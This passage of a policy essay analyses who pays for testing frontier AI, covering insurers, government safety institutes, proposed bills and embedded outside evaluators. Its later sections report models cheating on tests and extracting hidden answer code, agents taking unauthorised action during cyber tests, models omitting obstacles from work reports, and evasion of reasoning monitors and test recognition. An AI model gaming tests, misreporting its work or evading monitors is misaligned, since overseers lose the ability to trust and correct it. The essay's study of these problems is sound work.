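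An online marketplace could rate the systems instead, and might find it easier to commit to a policy. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras (2025), in *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, find that the best policy depends on what the rater wants. An example based on theirs has 25 good systems that are worth 100 to buyers and cost 50 to supply, and 75 bad ones that are worth nothing and cost 12.5. A rater who wants the largest total gain reveals everything, so buyers get only the 25 good systems, for a gain of 25 × 50 = 1,250. A rater who wants the most sales puts all the good systems in one group with 25 of the bad ones. The average system in the group is worth 50, just enough for the good sellers to accept. Sales double to 50, but supplying the bad systems wastes about 312, so the total gain falls by a quarter. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale therefore has a reason to keep its ratings vague.

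### Evaluators and insurers who serve many buyers

The remaining market solution is a business that tests once on behalf of many buyers. Commercial evaluators such as Artificial Analysis already do this for general ability. Certificates are spreading too, and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that they rely on established ones such as SOC 2, which covers how a company handles data. But these mostly cover how the vendor runs its organisation, and there is no equally established certificate for how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular task. If vendors end up paying for such certificates, evaluators may have the same incentive to be generous that credit rating agencies had.

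An insurer has a better reason to be accurate, because it pays when it is wrong. In the software example, each company had a 2 percent chance of losing 5 million dollars, so an insurer could expect to pay out 100,000 dollars per client. Once it had more than ten of the 200 companies as clients, the 1-million-dollar test would save the insurer more than 1 million dollars, so it would run a test that no single company would pay for. Catalini calls this kind of business "liability as a service" and expects the profits from AI to go to companies that understand its risks well enough to take them on.

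Such insurance exists but is new. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

When many clients use the same AI system, one test is useful to all of them, but insuring them together is dangerous because the system can fail for all of them at once. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer with many clients can predict its yearly payouts. If 100 clients use the same AI system, the insurer in the example has a 98 percent chance of paying nothing and a 2 percent chance of paying 500 million dollars at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission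 to exclude AI-related claims from some of their policies. An insurer that excludes these losses has no reason to pay for the test.

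## Whether governments test frontier AI too little

Even careful testing by buyers may not protect people outside the sale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning tools (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The attack happened while OpenAI was testing the model, so testing by customers would not have prevented it.

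Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing 10 billion dollars of harm, perhaps by helping criminals shut down hospitals. Its customers would suffer 100 million of that. A test costs 1 million dollars and would catch half of such dangers in time. On average, the test saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 10 billion = 5 million dollars in total, but only 50,000 of that goes to the customers. They would not buy the test even if they could share its cost perfectly.

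A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have good reason to run the test itself. But victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular system, and a small developer could not pay 10 billion dollars. Governments could run the test instead, but they can free-ride on one another much as buyers do. A country that would suffer a tenth of the harm saves only 500,000 dollars on average from the test, half of what the test costs.

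### What a test is worth when nobody has to act on it

Now suppose one government bears all the harm and can delay a system that fails the test. If the test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly delaying a harmless system, and a delay costs 20 million dollars, false alarms cost 1 million dollars on average. The test is worth 5 million dollars before costs, so subtracting 1 million for false alarms and 1 million for running it leaves a net value of 3 million dollars.

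This assumes that the government acts on every alarm. If it acts on only a share *a* of them, the net gain in millions of dollars is

*a* × (5 − 1) − 1.

A government that acts on one alarm in ten loses $0.6 million on each test, because it pays for every test but ignores most of the alarms. It must act on at least a quarter of them to break even.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely the harm is, which nobody knows:

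| Chance of harm | Net gain if the government acts on every alarm | Net gain if it acts on one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$1.5 million | −$1.05 million |
| 0.1% | $3 million | −$0.6 million |
| 1% | $48 million | $3.9 million |

Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should want the test even if the government usually ignores the results, while someone who puts it at 0.01 percent should oppose the test however strong the government's powers are. Much of the disagreement about government testing is probably about this number.

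Acting on alarms is also politically difficult, because companies will complain about delays and the people spared an attack will never know. At a 0.1 percent chance of harm, the test delays about 100 harmless systems for every dangerous one it catches, so a government that always acts will look wrong about 99 percent of the time. The delays are still worthwhile in the example, because a 1 percent chance of preventing 10 billion dollars of harm is worth 100 million dollars, five times the 20 million that a delay costs the company.

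Governments may therefore spend little on testing because their testing offices have weak powers. If nobody has to act on an office's findings, a finance ministry may be right to give it little money, since people could ignore the extra reports that a larger budget would produce.

### What governments spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before their release, with the developers' agreement. The government set aside £240 million for the institute in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million but doesn't state the period it covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives this amount as $161 million.

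The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Its staff is less than a third the size of AISI's. Congress has given it $10 million a year for three years, as FedScoop notes, although developers have released far more capable models in that time.

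Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs closer to 100 million dollars a year, but his bill provides 20 million. Transformer reports that a procedural rule in the House of Representatives kept the bill from providing more, so the figure is weak evidence of what anyone thinks the testing is worth.

The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but only one of the office's main units deals with the safety of advanced models. In 2025, the Commission offered about 9 million euros for outside help with assessing the risks of these models.

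Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes the most. By late October 2026, it had released results that year on named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, mostly about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In June, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still appeared on AISI's website in late July.

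Developers spend far more than this, though mostly on other things. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than 12 billion dollars, but gives no source. If the figure is right, AISI and CAISI's combined budget is less than 1 percent of what this one developer spends. It is probably fairer to look only at spending on testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards. At an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour, this one kind of test on one release cost 1.4 million dollars, nearly a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget.

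Neither comparison proves that governments spend too little. Most of a developer's budget pays for training models and serving customers, and a test does not become ten times more useful when a developer buys ten times as many chips. Food inspection also costs a tiny share of what people spend on food. Governments spend too little if one more test would prevent more harm than it costs, which depends on how likely the harm is, what the developer has already tested, and what happens after a bad result.

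Whatever powers governments have, spending could still be too low because they can rely on each other's work. AISI publishes many of its methods and results, which the United States and the European Union can read for free. CAISI's budget is a sixth of AISI's, even though most of the leading developers are American. It looks as though the United States has the most to gain from this work but is leaving it to others.

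### Who can require a test

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

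The Act does not require an outside evaluator but recommends that large developers use one, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

The US federal government relies on agreements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The White House Accord, which the heads of six large technology companies signed in September, includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026), but nobody can sue over it.

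Some states go further. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, and report serious incidents. In September 2026, the state added two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

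Illinois law requires audits, while NPR reported in the autumn that no law made outside evaluation compulsory. These statements could both be true, because an auditor can check that a company followed its own safety plan without testing a model or finding out whether the plan works.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger rules. Four of the proposals show how far apart they are:

| Proposal | Who would test or review | Who could stop a release |
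|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers with a government licence | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, if the developer does not follow the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The new department, whose approval every covered model would need |

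The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the summer, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would let the secretary suspend a model only if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have required developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice. In terms of the example, the developer would have had to buy the test but could still have chosen *a*.

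Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an even stricter standard in Anthropic's draft. The judge could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The alarms in the example would meet the damage threshold, but each has only a 1 percent chance of being right. A judge seems unlikely to stop a valuable product on those odds, even though a delay has the higher expected value.

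The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so strong powers would achieve little without enough people to use them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would require approval for the most advanced models and permanently ban AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill is still in committee.

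Senators have discussed something in between. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That could reduce testing if the federal duty were weaker than the state laws it replaced. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking the Senate to require independent audits and leave states free to go further. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

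None of this had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could pass. Trump still prefers that companies regulate themselves.

### The case against compulsory tests

When the UK set up its institute in 2023, critics said it might slow innovation or duplicate what companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye. Both objections have some merit, and we can use the example to judge how much.

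Government testing is worth less when it duplicates the developer's own tests. Suppose those tests catch and fix 80 percent of dangerous flaws, which cuts the expected harm from 10 million dollars to 2 million. A government test that catches half of what is left then saves 1 million dollars but still costs 2 million, counting false alarms, so it is no longer worth running. It would save even less if the government's testers tended to miss the same flaws as the developer.

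Developers also know their systems better, and can pay more for people who understand them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can earn much more elsewhere. But governments know some things that developers don't, particularly about weapons and foreign hackers. Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances. The objection about duplication therefore applies more to general tests of ability, which developers and commercial evaluators already run, than to tests that use secret information.

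Delay could cost far more than the tests do. If a new model is worth 10 million dollars a day to its users (another invented figure), making every model wait 30 days costs 300 million dollars per model. A test that catches half of all dangers would justify that wait only if the chance of a 10-billion-dollar disaster were at least 6 percent. This is a strong argument against a compulsory waiting period but a much weaker one against testing, because the government can test a model while the developer is still running its own checks, and delay only the models that fail.

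*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models the choice between a regulator's approval and a company's own judgement. In the model, a company pays for research, one result at a time, to persuade a regulator to approve its product, and it can stop whenever it likes.

Suppose a safe AI system is worth 100 million dollars to the public and an unsafe one costs it 900 million. A regulator that decides case by case will approve a system once it is 90 percent sure the system is safe, because the public then breaks even: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. If the regulator starts out 80 percent sure, the developer keeps testing until the regulator is 90 percent sure, and then stops. The public gains nothing on average from the approval, despite the testing.

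The regulator does better if it can commit to a higher standard, such as 95 percent. Each approval is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 million dollars. Some developers will give up before reaching the standard. If they give up when the regulator's confidence falls to 50 percent, the chance of approval is two thirds, compared with three quarters under the lower standard, but the public still gains 33 million dollars on average.

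But if research costs too much, a developer facing the higher standard may not start, and the public loses a product that was probably safe. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society is best off letting the developer decide. Their main application is drug approval, where trials can take years. Testing an AI system seems inexpensive compared with the harm that people worry about, which favours a regulator with a firm standard. But the months that a developer might lose to a competitor would hurt it more than the expense of testing, which favours letting the developer decide. The model also assumes that the regulator sees every result, which is optimistic for AI developers.

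A regulator may not use its powers well, either. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Companies also lobby over the rules, and Anthropic has even drafted a bill. The power to block a release makes an agency's tests more valuable, but it also gives people more reason to influence the results than if the agency could only write reports.

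Even an independent agency can test the wrong thing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that models cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability, and a model that gets a high score by cheating may be much less able than it looks. Testing can also do harm directly. In one of AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and changed its security, but a law that required many more such tests would create more chances for similar accidents.

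### Whether tests have changed what developers release

No government was involved in the best-known case of a test stopping a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests raised concerns about safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done.

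This supports the case for leaving testing to developers. OpenAI gave up a release while competing fiercely with Anthropic, though no law required it to. It had also recently introduced an alignment test that can block even internal use of a new model, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

But paying customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a developer has good commercial reasons to hold it back. The case is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well and endangered only other people, the situation in which the argument for government testing is strongest.

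OpenAI published a safety report for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after dropping the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

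It is hard to tell whether the new model fixed the problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds much like one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

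Those comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on the cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and containment before the release. The test clearly changed which model customers got and when, but it is doubtful that they got a safer model than the one they already had.

Government action has also changed releases, but the government's own tests seem to have played little part. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. The US government had considerable power to stop a release, at least for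 a while, but no one was required to act on its testers' findings.

That complicates the idea that CAISI's budget is small because its government is weak. The government could act, but it did not use CAISI's tests to decide when. Neither more money for CAISI nor more power for the Commerce Department would fix this by itself. A rule requiring the department to respond to a test result within a set time and give its reasons might fix the problem.

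The British institute, AISI, has had more effect without the power to block anything. The reports that accompanied GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. If developers fixed some of them before release, AISI's tests were useful without delaying anyone, and testing looks more worthwhile than it did for a government that could only block a model or allow it. A developer will usually accept a repair that is easy to make and spares it embarrassment. It has less reason to accept one that would make the product worse for customers, and AISI can't require it to.

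## What outside evaluators can find out and are allowed to report

When AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards, it can show the developer exactly what went wrong. It is much harder to estimate how capable a model is, or to tell whether it would behave as well outside a test. Outside evaluators also rely on developers for much of their evidence, and sometimes for permission to publish their findings. A test is worth paying for only if it is accurate enough to change somebody's decision and that person learns the result.

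### Three results for one model

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. A model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and hardly any sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of about four hours.

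In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
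|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

None of these treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may just have found a quicker way. Excluding the attempts with cheating leaves METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. If a government required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first treatment but not under the other two.

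METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion seems reasonable, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it, and OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores that METR used instead.

Time horizons are hard to measure even when models don't cheat. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR put its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR could add longer tasks, but timing a 200-hour task requires a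 skilled person to work on it full-time for five weeks.

A more precise number could also mislead, because METR's tasks are well defined and easy to mark, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for its own researchers' tasks. In October 2026, AI agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run the models.

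Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company figures that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, since an expert may need only a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer does. Naam argues that this difference is too small to explain the whole gap. The company figures are also limited, because the developers estimated them and chose what to publish.

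### What a noisy result is worth

In the example of government testing, one system in 1,000 would cause 10 billion dollars of harm, delaying a system cost 20 million, and the test cost 1 million. If the test catches a share *d* of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and the government acts on every alarm, the net gain in millions of dollars is

10*d* − 20*f* − 1.

The first row of the table shows the original test, and the other two rows show noisier ones:

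| Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems flagged | Chance that an alarm is right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | $3 million |
| 40% | 15% | 0.27% | $0 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.15% | −$2 million |

The third test catches 60 percent as many dangerous systems as the first, but it is worthless. A delay has a 0.15 percent chance of preventing 10 billion dollars of harm, so it is worth 15 million dollars but costs 20 million. A sensible government would ignore the alarm and lose only the 1 million dollars it spent on the test.

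Running a test many times reduces random error, but it does not correct for a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and harmless models always pass. If a dangerous model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9 percent, and a second pass on a similar test would barely lower it further.

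METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To find out whether they had, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Testing a finished model before release does not provide that access.

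### From outside tests to a desk in the building

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much they can rely on an audit. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for every frontier developer. For the most advanced developers, it recommends a near-term goal of reaching the next level, where auditors have more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

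METR's June test seems closest to the lowest level. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including its raw written reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR said it had not changed any conclusion because of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

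A short visit with a narrow purpose can still be useful. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October, it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Like the faults that AISI reports, these are specific enough to fix without first having to interpret a measurement such as a time horizon of 71 hours.

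Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

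The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level for now. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and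 that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right about a pilot project. The more important difference may be that a bank examiner reports to a regulator who can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish.

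### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI instead gives each evaluator the access it needs for a particular evaluation, and presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

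Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again.

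The terms for publishing vary as much as the access:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
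| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some lessons, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Six people with four months to check four claims are less likely to be overwhelmed by documents than six people who have to watch a whole company. A narrow scope also makes it easier for readers to see whether the team finished the job. But it lets the developer decide what goes unexamined. METR's alignment work at OpenAI covers a single training run, so readers would learn little from it about a problem in another run.

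OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo faces an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns from staff. If an employee says that a monitoring system failed for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold embarrassing facts that only its staff know.

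However, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. If readers treated every refusal as bad news, OpenAI would have a reason to confirm all but the worst statements, much as sellers of decent products have a reason to prove their quality. This incentive is weaker if OpenAI often refuses for harmless reasons, such as protecting a trade secret, because readers then learn little from any one refusal. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the agreements unacceptable.

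### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows that an evaluator with deep access can learn a great deal, though the public may get to see little of it. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If so, dangerous abilities could appear with less warning, and tests would go out of date sooner. The work began before the embedded team's arrangement and was separate from it.

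METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents on what AI had contributed to research. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but agreed beforehand to avoid some particularly sensitive subjects. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information.

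METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The most important public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, an estimate METR also considers very uncertain.

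Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers: those who used its best internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, the company would not improve its models 12 times as fast, because some of the time goes to waiting for experiments to finish. If a project is 60 percent staff work and 40 percent waiting, speeding up the staff work 12 times means the project takes 5 + 40 = 45 percent as long, so it goes only 2.2 times as fast.

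The amount of code that staff produce is another imperfect measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled what each researcher achieved. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

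The index could exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, but a normal rate would have been 13, then progress is about 1.5 times the normal rate rather than 1.9 times. Naam thinks much of the public improvement came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but more staff, data or experiments could have been.

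METR's estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress accelerates further. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, notes that METR's team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence. Most people who worked on the project accepted the estimate of roughly two.

### Comparing METR's estimate with Anthropic's

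Anthropic had published lower figures. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes data from newer models that Anthropic had not released.

These numbers conflict less than they appear to. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, so it is consistent with a best estimate of 1.9. A figure also depends on whether it covers the whole acceleration or only the part that AI caused. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the speed to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Unreleased models also matter, because a buyer or official who looks only at products on sale sees older technology than the company has.

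METR's disagreement with Anthropic's risk reports is more serious. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report had not adequately supported its case about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In November, METR reviewed public and private versions of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

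The two reviews are good evidence that METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic might not like. They also show why an outside evaluator needs private information, since someone who read only the public version in August would have had little chance of discovering that it understated the acceleration.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

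ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explaining the redactions. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

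The second reason is strong. If a method makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, publishing it to prove the speedup would do more harm than good. But the same reasoning could justify removing almost anything important, because evidence about why progress is fast also helps people make it faster. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chose correctly what to remove.

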